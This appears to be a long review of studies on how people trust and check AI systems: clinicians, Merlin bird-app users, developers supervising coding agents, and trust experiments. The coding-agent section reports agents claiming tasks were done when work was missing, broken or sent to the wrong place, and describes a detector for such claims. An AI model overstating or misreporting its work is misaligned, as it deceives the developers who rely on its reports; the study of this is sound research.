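For *Hello AI* (2019), Cai, Winter and colleagues interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions about prostate cancer, to find out what medical experts want to know when they first meet an AI assistant. Sivaraman and colleagues cite this study to support the point that clinicians need to understand a system's overall design and validation before they can trust it on individual cases, which an explanation of a single prediction can't give them. In *Improving Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI and XAI* (2024), Lee, Choo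 and Thilarajah wrote that how to introduce AI to people without technical backgrounds was still poorly understood, and they interviewed 12 health professionals and four students about it.

The sepsis researchers told their participants only that the system used historical data to recommend doses. Some of the clinicians who ignored it might have considered recommendations from a system with good trial results, but they disagreed about what evidence would be good enough. Two suggested a randomised trial, while P17 could imagine being convinced by a system that matched P17's own decisions 95% of the time. Such a system could do little to improve those decisions, though it might save P17 work.

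Clinicians may not follow the system until a trial has shown that it works, but a trial can't test its advice properly unless they follow it. Negotiation also makes the results harder to interpret. If a doctor gives the recommended fluids now and the recommended vasopressor two hours later, the researchers have to decide whether the patient received the system's treatment.

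## Everyday users of a bird identification app

Merlin Bird ID is a free phone app from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology. Users give it a photo or a sound recording, and it lists the species that match best, with reference photos and recordings of each. Unlike the clinicians in the sepsis study, who were introduced to an unfamiliar system during a video call, Merlin users chose the app themselves, and many have used it for months.

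Researchers led by Sunnie Kim at Princeton University interviewed 20 Merlin users in July and August 2022 and wrote two papers about the interviews. *Humans, AI, and Context* covers the users' trust in the app, and *Help Me Help the AI* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2022) covers what they wanted from explanations.

### Who took part and what the researchers asked

The researchers advertised on birding and AI forums and on Twitter, where they also contacted people who had tweeted about Merlin. They then chose active users with different combinations of knowledge:

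| | Little knowledge of AI | Some knowledge of AI | Works with or studies AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| New to birds | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Knows most local birds | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Long experience or bird-related work | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Some of these people knew a lot about AI and almost nothing about birds, and others the reverse, so the researchers could consider the two kinds of knowledge separately. But with one to three people for each combination of AI and bird knowledge, they couldn't measure how much either kind matters.

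The interviews took about an hour each. The researchers asked about everyday use, with questions including "How do you know if Merlin is correct or incorrect?", and about what people lost when Merlin was wrong. Eight said they lost nothing material, though many would be disappointed, and two worried about false sightings reaching scientists. The researchers therefore added two imaginary situations with more at stake. In one, participants take a sick bird to a vet who needs to know the species to choose a treatment but can't identify it. In the other, they can win or lose money on a game show by identifying birds, using only one resource, such as Merlin, a field guide or the internet.

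For the trust paper, the researchers read five transcripts and then chose a theory that fitted them, Mayer and colleagues' model of ability, benevolence and integrity. They built their codebook from the transcripts and the model, a method known as abductive coding. The model helped them organise what people said, but the study can't show that users think about trust in those three categories. For the explanations paper, one researcher coded all the interviews with the final codebook. The team chose not to calculate agreement between coders, citing McDonald and colleagues, because it regarded the codes as a shared interpretation. Both papers list the participants behind most findings, so readers can count how many people raised a point.

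### Three judgements about one app

The researchers separated three judgements that a single trust rating would combine: whether the app is trustworthy in general, whether to accept one identification, and whether to use the app in a given situation. Most participants said that Merlin was right nine or ten times out of ten and that they trusted it. Many still checked its identifications, and some wouldn't have used it for the sick bird. These four people show how the answers could come apart:

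| Participant | The app in general | One identification | With more at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| P15, experienced birder | Very impressed ("pretty insane") | Never relied on the app alone for a species they hadn't seen before | Worth trying for the sick bird; on the game show, only if they had to answer quickly |
| P6, AI specialist | Disappointed with photo identification | Might believe it for a common bird, but not for a very rare one | Doubtful about the sick bird; would use it for sounds on the game show |
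| P2, knows most local birds | Said sound identification often made mistakes | Couldn't gauge it without a percentage | Would use it in both situations |
| P11, AI specialist who knew nothing about birds | "Perfect", as far as they could tell | Couldn't confirm or reject it | Would use it on the game show because other resources required more knowledge |

P15 thought highly of the app but almost always sent its identification of an unfamiliar bird to more experienced birders. P2 was more critical but would have used it for the sick bird because doing so felt "like second nature".

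No participant described deciding against using Merlin in everyday life. This is weak evidence of trust, because the app is free and takes little effort to use, and users can ignore its results.

The imaginary situations changed more than the stakes. P4 reasoned that a bird neither they nor the vet could identify would probably be too ambiguous for Merlin too. P15 pointed out that sick birds are often young ones, which are harder to identify, and P6 assumed that Merlin hadn't learned from photos of sick birds. These people may have been responding to a harder task, not to the risk of harming the bird. The game show allowed only one resource, so participants couldn't use Merlin and then check its answer. To isolate the effect of stakes, the researchers would have needed to ask about the same bird twice, with different consequences.

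### What their trust was based on

Participants judged the app's ability mainly by its past results. P12 also reasoned that an app with so many users must be fairly accurate. But past results are informative only if the user can recognise a mistake, and P11, P12 and P13 said they knew too little about birds to assess the app's accuracy.

A field test suggests that the users' estimates were a little generous. Goodman's *Humans outperform Merlin Sound ID in field-based point-count surveys* reports on 144 bird counts in 2023, carried out by people and Merlin at the same time. Merlin's identifications by sound were correct 86% of the time, compared with 92% for the people. The gap in detections was larger, because Merlin missed many birds and made only 222 detections to the people's 382. Users may notice a wrong name on the list but will seldom notice a missing one, so their estimate of "nine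 out of ten" probably describes only the birds Merlin reported. Two phones running the app side by side produced different species lists in 57% of the counts, possibly because of their microphones or positions.

The researchers linked integrity to the developer's reputation. No participant knew in detail how Merlin worked, but 14 knew that it came from the Cornell Lab, and P14 said they trusted it for that reason. Not all 14 are evidence for the link, since participants could know who made the app without trusting it because of its maker.

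The researchers classed the birding community's good reputation under benevolence. P2 contrasted Merlin with advertisements and saw no "malicious intent" in it. P9 found voice assistants "creepy" because they might monitor people, but participants seemed less worried about Merlin, although it may collect their location. P18 said that birders try to be accurate and have little reason to sabotage anything. That remark could equally belong under ability, because bird experts labelled the photos used to train Merlin, and careful contributors produce better data.

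Reputation is reasonable evidence about an app as a whole, because a respected institute has expertise and would suffer if it released something poor. But the Cornell Lab's reputation is the same for every bird on the list, so it can't help a user decide whether a particular brown bird is a wren. In Lee and See's terms, trust based on reputation has low specificity.

### How they checked an identification

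Participants first judged Merlin's identifications against what they knew about birds. They were more willing to believe it if it named a species common in the area, and more sceptical if the bird was hard for people to identify. P1 became "a little bit more skeptical" with female sparrows and warblers, which may just look like small brown birds.

The rule of being suspicious only of difficult birds could lead users to miss some of Merlin's errors, because the app only sometimes struggles where people do. Audubon's *Merlin Is Magical, but It Still Makes Mistakes*, a 2023 article from the bird conservation organisation, gives the example of the Philadelphia vireo, whose song even experienced birders can confuse with that of the red-eyed vireo. Merlin analyses sound in three-second pieces, which may be too short to reveal the difference in rhythm. But the article also mentions Merlin identifying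 a red squirrel as a hairy woodpecker, and loud people as fish crows.

Some participants compared their photo or recording with Merlin's references. P10 checked whether the shape of the bill matched, and P20 played the reference sounds until one matched exactly. Novices can do this too, but may not know which details distinguish two similar species. Other participants tried to see a bird they had heard, or asked other birders. P4 found the names of local experts on eBird, the Cornell Lab's database of sightings, and wrote to them on Facebook or LinkedIn.

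P3, P4, P15 and P18 disregarded identifications they couldn't verify. P18 never added a bird to their records based on Merlin's sound identification alone. Beginners couldn't always do this. P13 said that if Merlin misidentified a bird they couldn't see, "I have no way to know that."

Many users outside the study seem to check less. Tim Carney, a volunteer eBird reviewer in Maryland, told Audubon that poorly supported reports had increased dramatically as more birders relied on Merlin. One user reported a little ringed plover, a bird native to Europe, in Arkansas. eBird's advice post *Merlin Sound ID* warns users against adding every suggested bird to a checklist. Reviewers don't see the wrong identifications that users reject, so they can't tell what share of users check. Some of the additional reports may also be right. Merlin's project manager thinks birders probably overlooked Philadelphia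 vireos in the past.

### What they wanted from explanations

In a survey during the interview, participants said they were curious about almost everything about Merlin's AI. When the interviewers asked how much effort they would make to find out, most said they wouldn't make much. The exceptions either worked with AI or were unusually keen on birds. P7 preferred not to know how the AI worked: "I don't want to ruin the mystique."

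The researchers also showed everyone three real identifications by Merlin. One was correct, one was a mistake that people would make too (a marsh wren identified as a house wren), and one was a mistake that people wouldn't make. They had no access to Merlin's model, so they made up explanations of four types:

| Mock-up | What it showed | What people liked | What they disliked |
|---|---|---|---|
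| Heatmap | Important areas of the photo, in red | Some found it intuitive | Too coarse, often covering the whole bird, and didn't explain why an area mattered |
| Examples | Similar photos of the species Merlin had named | Easy to understand and compare | Didn't say which features mattered |
| Concepts | Features such as "long beak", with a number for each | Similar to how birders identify birds | Features too general, numbers confusing |
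| Prototypes | Boxes that matched parts of the photo to parts of other photos | Specific and visual | Cluttered, with some unhelpful parts such as feet |

Fourteen of the 20 participants preferred the prototypes. But a real system might match less sensible parts of the photo, and P6 and P10 questioned whether such explanations would accurately reflect how Merlin identified birds. P20 worried that people would learn the wrong bird from a convincing explanation of a wrong answer. The study shows which designs people liked, but not whether any of them would help a user catch a mistake.

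All participants wanted practical information that would help them work with the app. Eight wanted it to show its confidence level, and P10 wanted it to mark when in a recording it detected each species. Several had already tested its limits, for example by playing it other animals' sounds or removing the location from a photo.

Many also tried to give Merlin better input. P9 pointed the microphone towards the bird, and P1 chose clear side views and sometimes increased the contrast before uploading a photo. A better photo might prevent a mistake that they would otherwise have to notice afterwards. P9 therefore asked about the heatmaps and examples, "Does it make you take a different photo?" The paper's title emphasises the wish to improve input, but Kim and colleagues name only four people who planned to use explanations for this. Fourteen wanted to use them to get better at identifying birds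 themselves.

Helping an AI system may not improve the user's decisions. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look*, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) asked 18 people, mostly graduate students in machine learning, to accept or reject a different system's identifications of birds. They judged 73.6% of identifications correctly when they could choose which parts of the photo the system used, and 72.7% when they saw only a fixed explanation, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the system repeated a wrong answer after they had redirected it, they rejected that answer only 53% of the time, perhaps because its consistency reassured them. Most of the birds were already clear and well centred, so the experiment doesn't show what effect a better photo would have had.

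### Remembering months of use

A laboratory session would hardly have shown P1's routine for preparing photos or P4's messages to strangers. People develop these habits over months, and the habits depend on having friends to ask, real birds to look for and a personal list to keep accurate. In a laboratory, the researcher also usually decides in advance what evidence participants can consult.

The researchers had to rely on participants' memories. Someone who accepted a wrong identification and never found out will remember it as a success. P18 may also have sometimes broken the rule about confirming every bird, but there is no record of P18's use to check. A diary or a log of identifications would have helped show whether this happened, but only an independent check of the birds could have revealed errors that participants never noticed.

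The choice of participants probably raised both their trust in Merlin and how often they checked its answers. Nineteen of the 20 used the app at least once a week. The study did not include people who had abandoned it after a string of mistakes, and the researchers acknowledge that past users and non-users might have answered differently. Recruiting through birding forums was also likely to reach people who care about identifying birds correctly and know others they can ask.

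### Users of other AI products

Recent studies of other products support the distinction between trusting a system and accepting a particular output. In a survey of 153 frequent chatbot users, *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) found no detectable association between trust and checking (r = 0.01, 95% CI −0.15 to 0.17). A strong relationship is therefore unlikely among frequent users, though a weak one is possible.

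In *More Than Just Access*, Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026) interviewed 19 blind and low-vision people who used tools such as ChatGPT and Be My AI for tasks like describing images and reading documents. Participants were happy to use AI to draft emails but preferred a person's help with financial or medical information. As with Merlin, prior knowledge made checking easier, and one participant caught a measurement error only because they knew the subject. A company's reputation had a less consistent effect. Some participants avoided companies they distrusted, but another used such companies' products anyway because they were so accessible.

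A birder can often wait for a hidden bird to appear, but a blind person who asks an AI tool to read a label may have no other way to check it. Participants in *Say It My Way* (2026), another study with blind users, wanted a sighted person or several AI tools to confirm information such as medication labels. Several tools could make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a sighted person's reading. Dey and colleagues also point out that people who use AI only when little is at stake have to know in advance which answers will matter.

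Users don't always blame the system when its output seems wrong. Zhou, Karaturhan and colleagues (2026), in *It became a self-fulfilling prophecy*, interviewed 14 current or former users of apps that track the menstrual cycle and predict moods and symptoms. When a prediction didn't match how they felt, most questioned themselves, and only two expressed doubts about its accuracy. A birder can ask someone else to look at the bird, but nobody else can observe a person's mood. Some of these users wanted the app to confirm that their feelings were normal. One woman changed the dates of past periods in the app until its predictions fitted her mood better. She could then no longer use the match to judge whether her cycle explained how she felt, because she had altered the data to produce it.

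## Developers supervising coding agents

A developer supervising a coding agent has much more to judge than a Merlin user, who judges one name at a time and can often look at the bird again. A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading and editing files, running commands and testing software. If a developer asks it to add a way for customers to reset their passwords, the agent might search the project for the relevant files, change several of them, run the tests, find that one fails and make another change. It may repeat this many times before it stops and summarizes its work.

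The developer may have seen only a few of the agent's steps. A command can delete data, or reading a file can expose a password, without leaving a trace in the finished program. The quickest way to find out what happened is to read the agent's summary, so the developer has to judge the summary as well as the work.

Three recent studies asked developers how they supervise coding agents. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) observed 13 developers with three to 25 years of professional experience. Each developer thought aloud while working on a task of their own for 45 minutes, then gave a half-hour interview. The researchers also asked questions during the task, so some remarks were prompted rather than spontaneous. A separate survey recruited 99 developers through AI-related projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, deliberately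 favouring enthusiasts.

For *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), Park, Arvi and colleagues held 90-minute sessions with 19 developers. After a short interview, each developer spent about 40 minutes on their own task while thinking aloud, then drew a diagram of how they supervise agents. The researchers derived seven stages of supervision from the diagrams and recordings: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching (correcting the agent with a new prompt), fixing by hand, and updating written instructions for later tasks. They had first shown participants an older model of how people supervise systems such as autopilots, and they acknowledge this may have influenced the diagrams. They then used the stages to analyse 102 Reddit discussions.

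For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers but didn't watch them work, so the figures depend on what the developers remembered and were willing to report.

| | When | Main tools | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | August to October 2025 | Cursor, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot | In the observations: Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5, o3, codex-1, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
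| Park and colleagues | Published in 2026; Reddit posts from May to August 2026 | Claude Code, Codex | Reported by tool |
| Wu and colleagues | August and September 2026 | Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Codex | Reported by tool |

None of these studies measured how reliable the agents were on the developers' tasks, so the studies can show how developers supervise agents but not whether the developers' trust was well calibrated.

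### One developer's session

One of Huang and colleagues' participants, P3, had ten years' experience and was improving a prototype for AI safety. He wanted its users to be able to score annotations from 1 to 4. He used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and let it choose the model automatically.

His prompt first described the finished feature. A user would hover over an annotation and press a number key, a small bubble would show the score, and saving would store it with the other data. He told the agent to ignore one panel of the screen for now. He then listed three steps: add a field for the score to the data, make the program respond to the keys, and draw the bubbles. The prompt ended, "Please do just step 1 now."

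P3 had therefore made most of the design decisions before the agent wrote anything, including the names of the two data types it should change. He also limited the agent to one step, so he had only a small change to check. Over the session, the agent averaged 1.5 steps per prompt, with a maximum of three.

P3 read the code changes and tried out the program. He probably needed to do both. The first step added a data field, which changes nothing on the screen, so he could check it only by reading the code. He could test the other two steps by pressing keys. When something needed correcting, he prompted the agent again instead of editing the code himself. Participants didn't have to finish their tasks, and the paper doesn't report whether he did.

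P3 checked the agent's work despite his high opinion of it, as many Merlin users did with the app, so his checking alone could have been mistaken for distrust. He said that he had used agents to move a project to React, a popular library for building interfaces, in three days. He thought it would have taken him about two weeks alone and said, "I don't think we've caught a single bug" since. The time saving is his own estimate, and nobody did the same work by hand for comparison.

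### Which work developers hand over

Huang and colleagues asked survey respondents which tasks they preferred to do with and without agents, and how an agent had performed on their latest task. They then counted how many people described each kind of task as suitable or unsuitable. These are some of the results:

| Kind of task | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small or simple tasks | 33 | 1 |
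| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Writing documentation | 20 | 0 |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
| General debugging | 12 | 8 |
| High-level planning, such as a system's architecture | 13 | 23 |
| Fitting in with existing or old code | 3 | 17 |
| Complex tasks | 3 | 16 |
| Business rules and other work that needs domain knowledge | 2 | 15 |

Developers' judgements of agents could vary with the complexity of the task, even within one activity. Fourteen people considered agents suitable for simple refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), and none considered them unsuitable. For complex refactoring, one person considered them suitable and four did not. In Lee and See's terms, this trust has high specificity, and asking only whether agents are good at refactoring would not have revealed it.

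The counts are rough, because respondents mentioned only the tasks that came to mind. The label "complex" may also be partly circular, since a developer might call a task complex because the agent failed at it. P3 considered his move to React a success, even though it was a large job. Huang and colleagues suggest it may have worked because React is common and the existing code provided a structure to follow.

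Wu and colleagues found that the type of activity had little effect on how much autonomy developers gave agents. Respondents rated that autonomy in 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). Testing received a 4 or 5 from 53% of respondents and planning from 34%. But average differences between activities explained only 2.1% of the variation in ratings, while differences between developers explained 27.6%, as some generally gave agents much more freedom than others did.

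Developers may still judge by task, because the 2.1% covers only differences that they share. If Ana lets an agent write tests but not documentation, and Ben does the reverse, both judge by task, but their ratings cancel out in the averages. Such personal patterns would be part of the remaining 70.3%, along with measurement error. The 11 activities were also too broad to separate simple from complex refactoring. A manager who knows only that a task is "testing" can therefore predict little about how closely a particular developer will supervise it.

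Developers also do tasks themselves for reasons unrelated to the agent's competence. In the same survey, 59% worked without an agent when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and 51% did so when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. A developer who writes a function by hand may therefore still be confident that the agent could have written it.

### What they inspect

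Nine of the 13 developers in Huang and colleagues' observations carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three others (P1, P4 and P5) were working outside their expertise. They didn't necessarily read the code, but they watched the agent's decisions and tested the program. Two of them refused to let the agent install extra software. The last developer, P12, wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain an unfamiliar project.

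The "vibe" in the paper's title refers to vibe coding, in which people trust an agent's code instead of reviewing it carefully. P1, P4 and P5 came closer to vibe coding than the title suggests, although all three remained sceptical. They also read the code least on the tasks they knew least about. Testing the program could reveal a broken button but might miss a security hole. Three people are too few to establish a pattern, and all 13 participants may have been more careful than usual because a researcher was watching.

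Developers often choose not to watch the agent. Park and colleagues' participants distinguished monitoring from waiting, which meant leaving the agent running and doing something else. One used the time to plan the next task, and another sometimes watched YouTube. Many alternated between the two, reading a few of the agent's messages and stopping it if something looked badly wrong. Once it finished, they tended to check the result in several ways. One developer first looked at how many tests passed and then tried to break the new feature by using it at random.

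These checks mostly concern the finished work, but agents may also ask permission during a task to run a command, open a file or connect to the internet. Developers seem to look at these requests less carefully. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% of respondents often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The figure was 61% among people who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among everyone else. Only 20% of respondents kept or checked a log of what the agent had done.

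The 61% is less alarming than it sounds because it includes anyone who often approved even one type of action without a close look, which can be reasonable for a familiar request. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. The results also don't rule out a substantial difference between careful reviewers and other developers (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.41 to 1.42). Developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines an agent has added and removed, were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action without a close look. Still, the results show that a researcher can't infer how someone handles an agent's requests from how they review its code.

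### What makes them tighten or loosen supervision

Developers intervene mainly to keep the agent on task. Respondents to the same survey most often intervened because the agent had misunderstood the request (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked it to (51%). Fewer intervened because it was about to run a risky command (34%), perhaps only because agents try to run risky commands less often.

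Past trouble may affect when people want an agent to stop and ask. Of those who had intervened over misunderstandings, 66% wanted the agent to check with them when instructions were ambiguous, versus 40% of the rest. When a correction doesn't work, some people stop delegating the task. One developer in Park and colleagues' Reddit sample found it less tiring to write the code by hand than to keep prompting for the same result.

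Developers can also supervise agents less closely if they do more work in advance. Some of the Reddit developers wrote plans that specified which files the agent could change and which test would show that it had finished. One claimed that good plans let agents run for days without interruption. Others set up software that ran a relevant test after every edit, or kept a file of the agent's past mistakes for it to read before later tasks. These accounts may describe unusually successful set-ups, and the researchers chose the discussions that were most informative about supervision. But they show that a developer can watch an agent less without believing it has become more competent, because other safeguards will catch its mistakes.

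Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy. In 66% of the 175 answers, developers asked for more reliable work, and in 59% they asked for limits on what the agent could do, a clearer view of its actions or a way to undo them. An undo button makes mistakes less damaging, which can be enough to change what someone will delegate even if the agent is no better at programming.

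Developers can also supervise agents less closely because they are short of time. Half the respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to prevent such shortcuts. Among respondents who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported knowing of none. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents.

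One possible explanation is that experienced users watch the agent's work instead of reading each request. Wu and colleagues cite usage records from Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more. Counting approved requests would therefore make these users look less attentive than they are.

### When the agent's report is wrong

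Developers who wait for an agent to finish instead of watching it work often start by reading its report. In the same survey, 41% said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of coding agents' reports. They also studied what these claims were like and how developers could check them.

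The reports came from SWE-chat, a collection of real programming sessions that developers had agreed to log. Of the 435 reports, 62 contained one unfaithful claim and 100 contained two or more. One researcher labelled the claims and another verified the labels, so the study doesn't measure how often two people labelling independently would agree. An unsupported claim may still be true, and the label "unfaithful" doesn't imply that the agent meant to deceive anyone.

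To find out what goes wrong, the researchers separately examined 339 claims that the agent withdrew or corrected after users challenged them. The table shows the main types and what a developer could check. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some claims belonged to more than one type.

| Problem | Share of claims | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The report overstated what the work achieved | 69.3% | Every required part, under the conditions it has to handle |
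| It misreported an action, a number or a test result | 13.3% | The full record or test output |
| It gave a wrong or unproven technical explanation | 12.4% | A test that separates the suggested cause from other possible causes |
| It credited work or evidence to the wrong source, part or version | 8.3% | Which file or version the evidence comes from |

In one session, a user wanted an agent to update a pull request, a proposal to add changes to a shared project. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported, "Done." But the user saw that the pull request still showed conflicts and challenged the report. The agent investigated and uploaded the work again, but nothing changed. It then discovered that it had sent the work to the main project, while the pull request was linked to a contributor's separate copy. It uploaded the work there and confirmed that the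 pull request now contained the changes.

The tests really had passed, so rerunning them would not have revealed the mistake. The user found it by looking at the pull request. In another session, an agent tested a plugin using a stand-in for the program it belonged to. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung as soon as the user tried it in the real program. Passing tests are good evidence only for what they test, so developers need to know what the tests covered.

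Yang and colleagues recommend concentrating on claims that affect what a developer will accept, release or build on. Checking these early can save work. After a user challenged a claim, resolving the problem took a median of three further messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent activity. The averages were higher, at 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes, because some cases took much longer. These times exclude the user's reading and thinking between messages. The sample contains only problems that somebody noticed, so it doesn't measure the effects of unnoticed ones.

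Another AI system can do some of the checking. The researchers built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to compare each claim in an agent's report with the record of the agent's work. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the same model was given only a simple request to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Instructions about what to look for probably helped, but the two methods differed in other ways too. The detector still missed about one unfaithful claim in eight, so developers would still have to check important claims themselves.

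Some developers in Park and colleagues' Reddit sample had agents from different companies review each other's work. This may catch mistakes that one model tends to overlook. But a reviewing agent that reads only the first agent's report could repeat the errors in it, so the reviewer also needs access to the files and test results.

### Which findings depend on the model

Huang and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2025. According to *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026), agents became considerably more reliable the following month, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. The list of suitable tasks and P3's habit of allowing only a step or two at a time are therefore likely to date quickly. The 37.24% figure could change too. Yang and colleagues present it as a description of their sample, so it shouldn't serve as an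 error rate for any particular model.

Ververs and colleagues compared articles that four early adopters wrote about their work in 2025 with a survey of 242 people in August and September 2026 to see what had changed. The early adopters had kept two tasks for themselves, one related to planning and the other to managing the information an agent works from. The agent users in the survey treated both as shared tasks. Better agents may explain this difference, but the four well-known experts could also have worked differently from most developers even in 2025. The survey also asked who should do each task, which may differ from who does it.

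The need to check whether an agent has understood the request seems to depend less on the model. Eight of the 13 developers observed in 2025 said that agents might do more than they asked, and about half of Wu and colleagues' respondents still intervened for this reason a year later. A more capable model may produce better guesses, but it has no access to requirements that the developer never wrote down. One of Park and colleagues' participants said they noticed such gaps only when reviewing the result. The need to match evidence to claims should also last, because testing one version doesn't show that another works.

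Developers' responsibility for their code has changed least. The four early adopters all held themselves accountable for code that an agent wrote, and Ververs and colleagues' respondents overwhelmingly agreed that developers must answer for an agent's mistakes. But in Wu and colleagues' survey, 46% worried that others would hold them responsible for code they didn't fully understand or no longer felt was theirs.

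## Experiments that test what participants say

Someone who has used an AI system for months can say what made them trust it, but not what they would have thought if it had behaved differently. Researchers can find out by experiment, varying the system's behaviour or explanations and comparing how people respond. Recent experiments have tested three claims that participants in think-aloud and interview studies often suggest: that they think less of a system when it surprises them, that explanations help them tell right outputs from wrong ones, and that their trust in a system guides how they use it.

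### Outputs that people didn't expect

In the sepsis study, P12 began to lose trust in the system when it recommended vasopressors for a patient whose blood pressure wasn't low. *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether unexpected outputs generally lower trust. In an online experiment, 218 German speakers assessed six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. They read each applicant's CV, saw an algorithm's rating of the applicant's suitability from 0% to 100%, and then gave their own rating.

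The researchers had asked six graduate students in industrial and organisational psychology to assess the applications, to establish the correct ratings. The algorithm's ratings were accurate for three applicants in a row and 40% too low for the other three. The researchers randomised which set came first.

After each applicant, participants rated how closely the algorithm's output matched their expectations and how much they trusted the algorithm. They rated its competence after each set of three.

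| | Accurate outputs | Outputs that were too low |
|---|---|---|
| How unexpected the output was (1 to 5) | 2.74 | 3.36 |
| Trust in the algorithm (1 to 5) | 2.97 | 2.53 |
| Perceived competence (1 to 5) | 2.89 | 2.71 |
| Gap between the participant's rating and the algorithm's (points out of 100) | 14.65 | 26.94 |

Hunsicker and colleagues used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third. The errors made outputs 0.62 points more unexpected, and each extra point of unexpectedness went with 0.72 points less trust. Multiplying these gives 0.45, nearly all of the difference in trust between the two sets. Unexpectedness also accounted for all of the difference in perceived competence.

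This supports what P12 and others said, but the analysis can't prove that surprise caused the loss of trust. The researchers varied the algorithm's accuracy, not how surprising it was, and participants answered the questions about surprise and trust at the same time. Someone irritated by a low rating might have shown it in both answers. The researchers had also registered a plan to treat perceived competence as the link between accuracy and trust, but they acknowledge that they gave expectation violation that role while writing the paper.

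People's ratings differed more from the algorithm's when it was wrong, but this is weaker evidence that they lost trust in it. A participant who ignored the algorithm and rated every applicant correctly would also have matched its accurate ratings and differed widely from its wrong ones.

Participants also lost trust when an accurate output surprised them. Unexpectedness correlated with trust at −0.68 for accurate outputs and −0.72 for wrong ones. Participants seem to have reacted to whether the system disagreed with their own view of an applicant, regardless of who was right. An assessor with poor judgement could therefore lose trust in a good system.

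Participants' overall opinion of the algorithm changed less than the trust they reported after each output. Perceived competence fell by only 0.18 points. When the researchers asked directly whether the outputs were accurate, the average answer was 2.72 for the accurate set and 2.51 for the other set. The experiment supports the claim that surprise lowers trust, but suggests that three bad outputs may do little to change someone's general view of a system.

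### Do first impressions last?

Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*, found that people who saw a system's strengths early relied on it too much and made more errors. Those who saw its weaknesses early made fewer errors but underestimated the system. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of empirical studies, attributes the second group's fewer errors to their relying more on themselves.

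Later experiments with more people found much weaker effects. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) showed participants blurred photos in which an image classifier had supposedly drawn a box around a face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place. The classifier was fictitious, so the researchers could decide when it made mistakes.

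In the first experiment, 359 people reviewed 40 images, and the box was right in 60% of them. For one group, accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second. For another, it fell from 80% to 40%, and for a third, it stayed at 60%. In the second experiment, accuracy changed between two sessions, and participants believed the researchers had updated the model in between. The two experiments had 713 participants in total.

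The order of the mistakes slightly affected how closely participants' boxes matched the model's within a single session, but not between sessions. It had no detectable effect on how accurate or trustworthy they said the model was. Its effects on the quality of their corrections were small and inconsistent.

The tasks may explain why the results differ. Pesenti and colleagues' participants could judge the box in each photo for themselves, so they had little need for a general impression of the model. In Nourani and colleagues' study, participants chose which items to inspect and couldn't correct the system. First impressions may also matter when people debug a system. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) tested whether debugging an AI system would help people rely on it appropriately. The results didn't support this, and the paper warns that showing people a system's weaknesses may anchor them to a low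 opinion of it, so that they rely on it too little.

These studies don't support a general rule that early successes or errors determine a person's later judgement. Researchers comparing assessors should still vary the order of the agent's decisions, because order can influence behaviour even when people report the same level of trust.

### Explanations of right and wrong answers

Half of Hunsicker and colleagues' participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as English skills and final grade, had affected the algorithm's rating. When the rating was too low, the bars were too low as well. For example, one chart showed an applicant's grade and English lowering the rating, although the CV showed an above-average grade and fluent English. The researchers expected participants to notice such contradictions and reject the rating.

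Participants who saw charts stayed closer to the wrong ratings than those who didn't (p = 0.003), though this effect was small (r = −0.17) and came from an exploratory analysis. The charts made no significant difference when the ratings were accurate. The paper reports p < 0.001 for the interaction between charts and accuracy, but its test statistic implies about 0.007, which is still significant. Participants who saw charts also rated their understanding of the algorithm higher, at 3.04 out of 5 compared with 2.58.

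In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested explanations that a language model writes in ordinary prose. They recruited high school graduates to judge a model's answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Most participants would have known enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problems. Each judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

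The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. The first group saw only the answer. The second also saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it had generated before answering, and the third saw a summary of the trace. The fourth saw an argument by another model that the answer was correct. The fifth saw two arguments by that other model, one for the answer and one against it.

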